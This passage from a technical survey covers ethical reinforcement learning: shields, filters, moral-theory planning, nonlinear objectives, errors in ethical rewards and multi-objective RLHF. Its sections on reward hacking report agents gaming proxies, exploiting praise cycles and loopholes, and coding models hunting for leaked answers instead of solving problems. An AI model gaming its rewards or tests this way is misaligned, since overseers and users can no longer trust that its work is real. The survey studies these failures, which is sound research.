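3. Repeat until no more states drop out.
4. In each remaining state, block the actions that break a norm or may lead out of the safe set.

The alley drops out in the second step, so the shield stops the robot at the entrance. An agent that starts in the safe set never breaks a norm, however little it has learned. This guarantee doesn't depend on any reward or weight, but it depends on the model. If the model leaves out a pedestrian who can step from behind a van, the shield won't guard against hitting one. The shield can also block too much, because even a one-in-a-million chance of a violation rules out an action.

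Shields and filters handle prohibitions and duties well, but they cannot encourage a praiseworthy act without making it compulsory. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' definition of an ethical policy in effect makes such acts compulsory by requiring the highest possible evaluative return, so it suits a filter. The two-stage calculation of the ethical weight described earlier begins by listing, for each state, the actions that preserve the highest ethical return. If an ethical policy exists and the agent can choose only from this list, it behaves ethically from the start of training and can learn its task with the individual reward alone.

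The filter seems better if the designer can control what the agent can do, because computing the weight would require the same model. The designer of a shared environment may not have that control. An agent trained behind a filter also never receives a penalty for the actions the filter blocks, so if the filter later fails or the owner switches it off, nothing in the agent's training discourages those actions.

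### Several moral theories at once

Everything so far assumes the designer has settled on one set of norms and action scores. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2025) instead evaluates the same plan under several moral theories, each in its own terms, such as a number of deaths or a list of duties. The people responsible for the system can rank the theories, with ties allowed.

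The method builds on a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a person imagines looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. For every plan and every outcome, the algorithm sets up an argument that the plan was acceptable. An argument for a rival plan attacks it if, for some theory, both of these conditions hold:

- the outcome violates the theory and the rival's outcome does not;
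- the plan was more likely than the rival to violate the theory.

Because of the second condition, bad luck alone does not justify regret. A plan's non-acceptability is the total probability of the outcomes whose arguments are attacked. The algorithm picks the plan with the lowest non-acceptability.

Kolker and colleagues apply this to a well-known dilemma, using one theory that counts deaths and another that forbids stealing. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house. If he waits two hours for his regular delivery, he dies with probability 0.84. If he takes Carla's insulin, both live with probability 0.6, one of them dies with probability 0.3 and both die with probability 0.1.

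| Plan | Expected deaths | Probability of stealing | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Take the insulin | 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 |

In Kolker and colleagues' method, the theory that counts deaths gives an objection to waiting only in the outcomes where Hal dies. The rule against stealing gives an objection to stealing in every outcome, so the method concludes that Hal should wait. A weighted sum would also favor waiting only if the penalty for stealing outweighed 0.34 expected deaths, an exchange rate that the designer doesn't have to state in Kolker and colleagues' method.

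The drawback is that it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose Carla had plenty of insulin and both were certain to live if Hal took some. Under the same rules, taking it would still have a non-acceptability of 1.0, and waiting would still have one of 0.84. Hal would have to accept an 84% risk of death to avoid a theft that harms nobody. The designer could prevent this by ranking the saving of lives above the rule against stealing, but would then need to know in advance which theory should take priority.

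Kolker and colleagues also describe Ecoffet and Lehman's 2021 voting method for reinforcement learning. The method gives each theory a credence, a number expressing how much confidence people place in it, and a limited number of votes. It then learns how to cast each theory's votes on the agent's actions at each step. Multiplying all of a theory's utilities by ten gives it no extra votes, which is another way to avoid the problem of scale. Unlike the planning method, this method requires every theory's judgements to be expressed as utilities and averaged over uncertain outcomes.

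Both methods find the best available compromise, even when no option satisfies everybody. Kolker and colleagues contrast this with a constrained framework called the Ethically Compliant Autonomous System, which may report that no moral solution exists. That may be a defect in some settings, but in others a robot that stops and asks for help may be preferable to one that carries out the least bad plan.

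### Fair on average or fair every time

Some trade-offs are not optimal under any weighted sum. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2025) gives the example of a robot taxi that has time for three rides in neighbourhood A, two in neighbourhood B, or one in each. For a weighted sum to favour one ride in each, a ride in B would have to count at least twice as much as a ride in A but also no more than a ride in A, which is impossible with positive weights.

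A non-linear score can rank the balanced option highest. Peng and colleagues use the geometric mean, which for two objectives is the square root of their product. The balanced option scores 1, and each of the others scores 0 because it leaves one neighbourhood with nothing.

With a non-linear score, it matters whether the designer scores the average outcome or averages the scores of the outcomes. Suppose the taxi tosses a coin each morning and serves only A or only B that day:

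| Policy | Average rides in A and B | Score of the average | Average of the daily scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ride in each | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 1.5 and 1 | 1.22 | 0 |

The coin toss looks better than the balanced policy if we average its outcomes and then score the average, but it looks worthless if we score each day's outcome and then average the scores, because one neighbourhood goes without every day. The literature calls the score of the average "scalarised expected returns" and the average of the scores "expected scalarised returns". They are always equal for a weighted sum, which is why the distinction has not come up before.

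Deschamps and colleagues recommend the first for a policy that runs many times and the second when each run has to be good in itself. In their example of the truck with two clients, a policy that chooses between them at random is fair over many days, but a client who receives nothing today may end the contract. In ethical applications, it also matters whether the same people are affected each time. If the same residents use a taxi all year, good days can make up for bad ones, but pedestrians who meet a delivery robot only once don't benefit if it treats someone else better tomorrow.

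The same distinction applies to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' evaluative reward, which gives the same average score to a robot that helps one pedestrian on every trip and a robot that helps two on half of its trips and none on the rest. If the designer instead averaged the square root of the number helped on each trip, the first robot would score 1 and the second about 0.71.

Confusing the two orders can cause an algorithm to discard good policies. *Decision-Theoretic Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) examines Space Traders, a small test problem with nine policies. One policy is worth keeping for users who care about the outcome of a single run, although another does at least as well on average on both objectives and better on one. An algorithm that stores only average returns, like the hull algorithm used to compute the ethical weight, would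 discard the first policy. Hayes and colleagues therefore store the full distribution of returns for each policy, which takes much more memory.

As with the truck, the agent has to remember what it has already earned. Peng and colleagues imagine a choice between future rewards of (1, 1) and (10, 0), scored by their product. Taken alone, the first is better, with a product of 1 against 0. But for an agent that has already collected (0, 10), the totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second is better, with a product of 100 against 11. Peng and colleagues restore a form of the Bellman equation by adding the rewards collected so far and the time remaining to the state.

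To keep the number of states finite, the algorithm rounds the collected rewards down to points on a grid. With two rewards that can each total up to 100 and a grid spacing of 0.1, there are about a million combinations for every original state. A third such reward would raise that to about a billion. The algorithm is proven to come close to the best average score only when the scoring function is smooth, meaning that its value changes little when the rewards change little. A rule that gives a score of zero to any trip with a violation is not smooth, so the proof does not cover strict norms.

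### Changing the trade-off after training

A designer may not know at the start which trade-off people want. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose training a set of policies, one for each plausible set of preferences, and choosing among them once the agent is in use. The agent begins with a default policy and observes how the user reacts, for example through facial expressions. It then estimates which objective caused any dissatisfaction and switches to another policy in the set, which requires no further learning.

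One version of the update changes the preference for objective i by

Δᵢ = αᵢ × reaction × (observed reward − ideal reward) − τᵢ

where αᵢ sets the size of the change and τᵢ is a threshold. If the user reacts badly and the observed reward was below the ideal, both factors are negative, so the objective gains importance. Taken literally, the formula also lowers every preference by τᵢ when the user does not react at all, so the threshold is presumably meant to block small changes instead.

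Harland and colleagues report no experiment. They acknowledge that the agent can correct itself only after it has behaved badly, and suggest that it should explain itself and make amends. A more basic difficulty is that the person whose reactions guide the agent may not be the person it harms. The owner of a delivery robot is pleased that parcels arrive sooner, but the pedestrians it drove past are no longer there to show their disapproval. Letting users choose only among policies that already respect the norms would limit the harm, and the designer could find those policies with any of the methods that give ethics priority.

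### Requirements and guarantees

The guarantees below hold only under each method's own assumptions.

| Approach | What the designer needs beforehand | What it guarantees | Violations while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed ethical weight | A full model of the environment | Every optimal policy is ethical-optimal, if an ethical policy exists | Possible |
| Lexicographic Q-learning | A ranking, and a tolerance below the smallest real difference between actions | Convergence to the lexicographically best policy | Possible |
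| Lexicographic deep learning | A ranking, and for some methods tuned thresholds | Convergence to a lexicographic optimum, perhaps only a local one | Possible |
| Constrained MDP | A limit, which must equal the best achievable ethical return to express a ranking | The most individual return within the limit, on average and from the starting state | Possible |
| Filter on the current action | Norms, and a way to check each action against them | No forbidden action as long as a permitted one is available | Only when every action is forbidden |
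| Shield | Norms, and a model of which states can follow each action | No violations from any state in the safe set | None from the safe set |
| Planning with several moral theories | Transition probabilities, the theories and their ranking | The plan with the lowest non-acceptability | None, because planning comes before acting |
| Non-linear score, averaged over outcomes | A smooth score function and few rewards | An average score close to the best possible | Possible |
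| Adjustment after training | A set of trained policies, and a way to interpret reactions | Nothing proven | Possible, and also after deployment |

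## How errors in the ethical rewards pass into the guarantee

Methods that use weights, rankings or shields all take the ethical standard as given. The ethical-weight theorem guarantees that optimal policies are ethical according to RN and RE as the designer wrote them. If the designer forgot a norm or scored an action wrongly, the theorem still holds, but a successful learner acquires the wrong behaviour.

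### Violations nobody listed

The ethical reward is 0 for any action that has no norm and no positive score, so anything the designer forgot is permitted by default. If a forgotten violation saves time, an optimal agent commits it at every opportunity. Increasing the weight on the ethical reward doesn't prevent this, because the reward for that action is still zero.

Such an omission can stay hidden during testing. Suppose the designer of the 2021 civility game had forgotten the norm against throwing rubbish at the other agent. Throwing it would still have an individual return of 4.67, but its ethical return would be 0 instead of −10. Using the bin has an individual return of 0.59 and an ethical return of 2.4, so the threshold for the weight would rise from 0.7 to 4.08/2.4 = 1.7. An agent trained just above that weight would still use the bin because of the praise for doing so, and a test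 in this game would not reveal the omission. But if somebody removed the bin and the agent kept learning, it would start throwing rubbish at the other agent, because that earns 4.67 and pushing the rubbish aside earns only 2.27.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when a simplified reward, called a proxy, can safely replace the true one. It calls the two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and earns a true reward of 1 for each room. A proxy that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable, because it never reverses a true preference. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms.

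Omitting part of the ethical reward can change what an agent with a task learns, even if the resulting proxy is unhackable. The definition of unhackability allows a proxy to assign equal value to two policies when one is truly better, and in an ethical embedding the individual reward breaks such ties. If cleaning a room lowers the robot's individual reward by 0.1 points because it uses battery power, the proxy that omits the kitchen leads the robot to clean the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen.

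### Wrong scores under strict priority

Skalse and colleagues also consider a proxy that gives every room a reward of 1, when the true rewards are 1 for the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen. If the robot has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, it picks the other two, which are worth 2.5 instead of 3. If the kitchen were worth only 2, the same proxy would lead to the right choice. A proxy can therefore be far from correct without doing harm, as long as it ranks the available policies in the right order.

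The reverse also holds. A tiny error can change an agent's whole behaviour if it puts the wrong policy first. Suppose a delivery robot can help a pedestrian across the road at either of two crossings. Both ways of helping are equally good, but the designer gives one a slightly higher score:

| Where the robot helps | Correct ethical return | Ethical return as written | Individual return |
|---|---|---|---|
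| Near crossing | 0.80 | 0.80 | 15 |
| Far crossing | 0.80 | 0.81 | 5 |

With the correct scores, the two policies tie ethically and the robot uses the near crossing. With the written scores, only the far crossing counts as ethical. The gain from using the near crossing is 10 and the mistaken ethical gap is 0.01, so the embedding must set a weight above 1,000 to make the robot use the far crossing. The robot then gives up 10 points on every trip and nobody benefits. A designer who guessed a weight of 2 would have done better here, because the error would have added only 0.02 to the far crossing's score, too little to outweigh the gain of 10.

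A computed weight of 1,000 is at least a warning, and the calculation identifies the pair of policies responsible. A lexicographic learner would make the same mistake without producing that number. There is also no warning when the error favours what the agent would do anyway. If the near crossing were actually dangerous but had the higher ethical score, it would be better on both returns as written, so the weight would have no conflict to settle and the threshold would look normal.

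### Norms about the past

The normative reward RN(s, a) depends only on the current state and action, so a norm about the past works only if the state records the relevant events. Suppose a delivery robot must tell its owner if it has scratched a parked car, but its state contains only its position and its parcels. If the designer penalises the robot whenever it doesn't report a scratch, it will report scratches that never happened, and without that penalty it will never report any.

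A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that arises from breaking another duty. Neufeld lists these among the unsolved problems in training agents with norms. In Neufeld's logical system, an agent can perform only one action at a time, so a duty to do one thing implies a ban on doing anything else. This ban can rule out the action that would make amends. Neufeld leaves open whether an agent could learn to handle such cases without a filter on its actions.

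Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which is a reward that ignores history. Two of their examples are to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is, and to take a certain action in exactly one of two states.

The second example has a short proof. Suppose a robot passes two houses and should leave a notice at exactly one of them, no matter which. Let p and q be the discounted rewards for leaving a notice at the first and second houses, respectively.

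1. Both acceptable policies must be equally good, so p = q.
2. Leaving one notice must be better than leaving none, so p is greater than 0.
3. Leaving two notices then earns 2p, which is more than either acceptable policy earns.

If the designer rewards a notice at the first house and penalises one at the second, the robot has to go to the first house even when the second is on its way. The embedding relies on the individual reward to choose among all the ethical policies, so those policies must be equally good under the ethical reward.

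Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. This was impossible for some of the sets, and it became harder as the acceptable policies grew more different from one another.

These limits depend on what the state includes, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out. In the notices example, the state only has to record whether the robot has already left one. A reward machine adds this kind of memory. It is a small automaton that changes its internal state when certain events happen and gives rewards based on that state. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express the exactly-one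 pattern. According to *Reward Machines* (2020), they can express every pattern of events that a finite set of regular expressions can describe, but cannot keep an unlimited count, such as how often the agent has been somewhere.

Ordinary reward machines also produce fixed numbers. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends them to rewards that vary at random, which would matter if the praise came from people whose reactions differ. But in every version, someone must first notice that a norm requires memory.

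Keeping several rewards separate is another way to avoid the limit. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that several rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. For the notices, one reward could be +1 per notice and the other −1 per notice. Ignoring discounting, only a robot that leaves exactly one notice has a return of at least 1 on the first and at least −1 on the second. A weighted sum of the two rewards cannot single out this behaviour, because every policy scores 0 with equal weights, and the robot prefers to leave either no notices or two with unequal weights.

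Some norms concern what could happen. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) give the example of an instruction to remain able to return to the starting point, whether or not the agent ever does. A street robot might similarly have to leave enough room for a wheelchair, even when none comes. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express such a norm in any one known environment. The designer lists the states from which returning is impossible and penalizes them. But no single reward expresses the norm in every environment, so the designer has to rewrite the list whenever the street layout changes.

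### Praise that the agent can collect repeatedly

If the bonus for donating is too large, an agent can gain by taking an apple and donating it again, as in the small apple game. In the 2025 gathering game of Mayoral-Macau and colleagues, the bonus is 0.7 and the penalty is 1, so each donate-and-take cycle reduces the undiscounted ethical return by 0.3.

If donating had earned 1.2, the same cycle would have gained 0.2. A hundred cycles would have taken 200 of an episode's 500 steps and added 20 to the agent's ethical return, although the agent would have broken the norm a hundred times and helped nobody. With discounting, the cycle adds to the ethical return only if the discount factor is above about 0.83.

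Whether the agent would do this also depends on its individual reward, since it loses a point when it donates. If it regains the point when it takes the apple back, the cycle leaves its individual reward unchanged and, without discounting, increases its total reward at any positive ethical weight. If it does not regain the point, the cycle increases its total reward only at ethical weights above 5. In that case, at the weights of 2.5 and 1.72 that the search found, the agents would probably have donated normally despite the faulty bonus.

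The design procedure would remove this protection. The reference agents put the ethical reward first, so they would learn to cycle if training went well. The search would then reject the weights at which agents donate normally, because those agents' ethical return is too low, and continue upwards past 5. The designer would end up enforcing cycling because of an error in the bonus that would be harmless without the strict priority.

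A cycle can also arise if a norm's threshold is off by one apple. An agent that has 41 apples and donates one still has the 40 it needs to survive. If the designer accidentally applied the norm only to agents with more than 40 apples, this agent could take its apple back without a penalty and gain 0.7 each time. It would break no written norm, so counting violations would not reveal the problem.

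A designer can look for cycles by checking whether any sequence of actions that ends in the state where it began has a positive ethical return, but not every such sequence is a fault. A robot that helps a different pedestrian each morning and then goes back to its depot deserves praise every time. If the state does not record whom the robot has helped, the check does not distinguish it from one that keeps leading the same person back and forth across the road.

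### Theory and evidence on wrong rewards

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Skalse and colleagues cite a boat-racing game in which the boat went in circles collecting bonus items and never followed the course.

Their main theorem shows that this possibility is hard to exclude. If all policies are allowed, including random ones, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. This is because a return is a linear function of how often, after discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. If the policies can vary slightly in every direction, two different linear functions will always rank some pair of them in opposite orders. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. However, for a finite set of policies, such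 as the deterministic ones, an imperfect but unhackable proxy nearly always exists.

Almost any mistake in RN or RE therefore makes the written ethical reward hackable. But the theorem about the ethical weight concerns only optimal policies, and a hackable reward may still have the right optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict. It also counts cases where a policy has a low written reward and a high true one, and a learner is unlikely to discover such a policy.

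However, a reward with the right optimal policy helps little if the agent never finds that policy. Skalse and Abate note that a Markov reward can make any deterministic policy optimal, provided the policy depends only on the current state. They still require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because finding the best one is often impossible in complex environments. By that standard, a single reward cannot express a lexicographic ordering except in degenerate cases.

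*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition of reward hacking. It assumes a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs only if optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the reference policy's. For a delivery robot, the reference policy could be the behaviour of human couriers. A faulty ethical reward would then count as hacked if a robot trained on it behaved worse than the couriers.

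Experiments suggest that wrong proxies often cause harm, but not always. Skalse and colleagues describe work by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxies by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the true reward rose along with the proxy at first, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. A designer who checked the agent only early in training would have seen only improvement. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that in text-based games, agents trained to maximise reward often reached their goals through unethical actions.

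Recent language models also exploit gaps in their instructions and tests, though at very different rates. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that use software tools, exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate with the 0.6% of DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model without the same reinforcement learning. It treats the difference as suggestive evidence from one model family, and warns against pooling rates from different tasks and test set-ups.

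*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave coding models hard problems in an environment that no longer leaked the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The paper interprets them as a shortcut the models learned in earlier training environments that did leak answers. If that is right, correcting a faulty reward may not remove behaviour that a model has already learned from it.

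In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played series of text games with a deliberate loophole. Two never used it in this setting. The other three often needed several games to find it, but after using it once, they almost always used it again. An agent might similarly discover a praise cycle late in training and then keep using it, so a short test could miss this behavior.

These experiments used task rewards, and none of the models was trained on a computed ethical weight. They are most similar to the ethical case when the list of norms omits a violation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models guess an answer and then check it because their training rewarded only the final answer. Such a reward scores a guessed answer the same as a derived one, just as a list of norms that omits blocking a ramp scores a robot that blocks one the same as a robot that does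 not.

### The case for written norms

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues accept that learning from people is convenient, because the designer doesn't have to define ethical behaviour for every situation, but they still prefer explicit norms. If a robot with written norms misbehaves, its designer can find the faulty norm, correct it and compute a new weight. This is an advantage over a reward stored in a neural network, where an error may be impossible to locate.

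Having several rewards can also make mistakes easier to find. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert argue that each objective can act as a safeguard against the others. An agent that pursued human happiness by locking people into a comfortable prison, for example, would score badly on human autonomy. A reader of their essay adds that people can inspect the separate scores and change how the agent combines them while it runs.

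Strict priority weakens this safeguard, because a lower-ranked value can never correct an error in a higher-ranked one. With moderate weights, a large loss of autonomy could outweigh a small mistaken gain in happiness, but it cannot if happiness ranks first. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that more objectives may make an agent harder to predict, and that scaling the objectives suitably is still an unsolved problem.

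Inspection works best for catching scores that look wrong. It is less reliable for missing norms, which the reader has to think of independently. The praise cycle is even harder to spot, because a bonus of 1.2 for donating and a penalty of 1 for taking both look reasonable until someone notices that an agent can gain reward by repeatedly taking and donating.

### Partial remedies

A designer who is unsure about the ethical reward can write several candidates and average them. The average is still an ordinary reward, so the designer can compute a weight for it. But strict priority magnifies doubts as well as errors, so a slight suspicion that an action is wrong can have the same effect as prohibiting it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an action breaks a norm with a penalty of 1, and avoiding the action loses 10 points of individual reward. The average penalty is 0.01, so the embedding again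 needs a weight above 1,000 to make the agent avoid the action.

A more cautious designer might choose the policy whose worst ethical return across the candidates is highest. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward cannot express this rule unless one candidate always gives the lowest return. The designer would therefore have to give up the ethical embedding and use a special learning algorithm. Neither approach helps with a norm that is missing from every candidate.

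A robust weight, one large enough for a whole range of possible environments, protects against errors in the model of the environment but not against errors in the ethical score. A weight of 1.8, for example, would cover the civility game with the bin in its original place or one step further away. But the agent learns from the score as written, and a larger weight gives any mistake in it more influence. Treating ethical differences of up to 0.01 as ties would fix the example of the two crossings, but at the risk of overlooking real differences of that size.

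Abel and colleagues provide a way to test whether any reward can express a specification. The designer names the acceptable policies, and an algorithm compares them with every policy that differs from one of them by a single action. In polynomial time, it either returns a reward that makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal or reports that none exists. Running this test before training would expose the problem with the two notices. But the designer must already know which policies are acceptable, and the algorithm cannot detect a mistake in that list. Abel and colleagues also prove that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

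Other tests examine the trained agent. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) states duties in a formal logic, checks whether the agent's policy fulfils them, and changes the policy if it does not. To test a contrary-to-duty obligation, it forced the agent to break its first duty and checked whether the second one held from there. After the policy was changed, the agent could no longer collect some of the coins that earned it rewards. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) also keeps the agent's task separate from its norms, and calls designing a reward that balances obligations and permissions "full of pitfalls". Tests like these can catch a norm that the rewards failed to convey but not one that nobody wrote down, so it helps if different people write the norms and the tests.

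*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses feedback to correct a faulty reward. Under its assumptions, a policy that is optimal for the repaired reward has at least as high a true return as the reference policy. This rules out reward hacking as *Correlated Proxies* defines it, but it is much weaker than the original guarantee. If the reference policy comes from human couriers who ignore pedestrians half the time, a robot that does the same would meet this standard.

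The designer can also learn a separate ethical reward for each value from people. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, do this using comparisons and demonstrations, and also estimate how much weight each person gives each value. They tested the method in a simulated fire-fighting task and on a road network modelled on Shanghai. The method partly answers the objection that learned rewards contain no explicit values, but it can still reproduce people's bad habits.

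Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues point out that inferring a reward from behaviour has no unique solution, because many rewards can explain the same choices. On the road network, correlations between the values made people's priorities harder to learn. If the safest route is nearly always also the most comfortable, a driver's choices barely show which value matters more to them. When roadworks force a choice between safety and comfort, an agent with a strict ranking would follow whichever priority the algorithm happened to infer.

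## Training language models on several reward signals

Nobody can write a norm for every sentence a chatbot might produce, so developers of language models usually learn the rewards from people's judgements. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token. The reward normally arrives only when the response is complete.

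### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that developers have already trained to imitate good answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, describe the procedure:

1. The starting model writes two responses to each prompt, and people mark the one they prefer.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each response a number r. Training fits these numbers to the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
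3. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π and π₀ are the probabilities the trained and starting models give it. The subtracted term is the KL penalty, and its average is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Wu and Lin used to compare an agent with people. The penalty keeps the responses varied and limits how far training can exploit mistakes in the reward model.

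The optimal model for this problem gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and one has a reward 1 point higher. With β = 0.5, the optimal model gives the better answer e² ≈ 7.4 times as often as the other, or 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000.

A single overall preference can hide a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed answer is more helpful, while a refusal that mentions the legal risks is less harmful. Its annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness (69.0%) and safety (66.5%) separately than when they gave a single overall preference (61.7%).

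### Weighted sums of reward models

The simplest way to use separate judgements is to train one reward model for each and add them up:

E[w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))]

The weights usually sum to 1. Doubling both weights has the same effect as halving β, so their overall size matters as well as their ratio.

The scale of a learned reward also depends on how predictable people's choices are. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 1-point lead means that people prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a 2.9-point lead means that they prefer it 95% of the time. If people typically agree 95% of the time on which answer is funnier but only 73% of the time on which is safer, equal weights give a typical difference in humour almost three times as much influence as a typical difference in safety.

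Each choice of reward weights requires a new training run. Rame, Couairon and colleagues argue in *Rewarded soups* (2023) that this is impractical for large models because people's preferences vary so much that developers would need to train and store a model for nearly every combination of weights.

### A cost limit with an adaptive weight

Safe RLHF replaces the fixed weight with a limit on harm, as in a constrained MDP. Dai and colleagues train a reward model R on comparisons of helpfulness and a cost model C on comparisons of harmfulness. The cost model cannot learn from comparisons alone where harm begins, because they depend only on the differences between scores, and adding the same constant to every score leaves those unchanged. Annotators therefore also label each response as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm, and the cost model learns to give unsafe responses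 positive scores and safe ones negative scores.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Because that is hard to enforce, Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

where d makes the limit stricter or looser. With d = 0, nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 9 meet the limit exactly, so very safe answers can make up for a seriously harmful one.

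A Lagrange multiplier λ, which rises when the average cost is too high, enforces the limit, much as in the MALPPO algorithm for the gathering game. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also process images, updates it as follows:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost relative to the limit)

With α = 0.1 and an average cost 2 points above the limit, λ rises from 1 to about 1.22. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, so the weights on reward and cost sum to 1. The weights are equal at λ = 1, and the cost has 80% of the weight at λ = 4.

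Dai and colleagues applied Safe RLHF three times to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had found by trying to provoke harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, human annotators judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful.

The new prompts and fresh judgements in each round probably contributed to this improvement, so it can't be attributed to the adaptive weight alone. A comparison with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100 is more informative. Weights of 0.5 and below or 5 and above improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, with GPT-4 as the judge. The comparison didn't include any weights between 2 and 5, where the best fixed weight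 could lie.

In the first round, the cost model correctly identified the more harmful of two responses only 74% of the time on test data. The multiplier depends on the cost model's scores, so it does not adjust for harm that the cost model misses.

Later methods change the limit or how training enforces it. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, while RAD constrains the distribution of costs instead of just their average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty.

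### Direct training on preferences

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It rearranges the solution to the KL-penalised problem to express the reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it. This reward equals β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The term cancels out in comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, so developers can substitute β log(π/π₀) for the reward in the Bradley–Terry model and fit the language model directly to people's choices.

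Zhou and colleagues extend this to several objectives in a method called MODPO. To balance helpfulness and harmlessness, they first train an ordinary reward model for harmlessness, then train the language model on the helpfulness judgements. For each pair of responses, let D be the difference in β log(π/π₀) between the more and the less helpful response, and let H be the difference in their harmlessness rewards. Training minimises

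−log σ((D − w_harmless × H) / w_helpful)

Suppose both weights are 0.5, and the more helpful response scores 1 point higher on helpfulness but 2 points lower on harmlessness. The loss is lowest on average when (D + 1)/0.5 = 1, so D = −0.5. The model therefore moves towards the less helpful response, which matches the weighted sum of the score differences, 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Across six weightings of the two, MODPO achieved trade-offs at least as good as those from weighted-sum RLHF. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for weighted-sum RLHF. They evaluated the results with reward models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than human judges. MODPO still needs a separate training run for each choice of weights.

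### Averaging models or their predictions

Rame and colleagues train just one model per reward, all from the same starting model. They then average the models' parameters, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here λ is the share of the first model. They call the result a "rewarded soup", and users can choose λ after training.

They hypothesize that the averaged model does at least as well on each reward as picking one of the two models at random, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. This is not obvious, because a neural network's output does not change in proportion to its parameters. The hypothesis is plausible when the models share a pre-trained starting point and their parameters stay close together, but it fails for models trained from scratch.

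Rame and colleagues tested the method on LLaMA-7B, using one reward for the completeness of summaries and another for their factual accuracy. To compare trade-offs, they scored each method by the area between its curve of results and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. The soup scored 0.367 on news articles, compared with 0.340 for weighted-sum training, and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 1.186. It came close to weighted-sum training, which takes more compute, with only two training runs.

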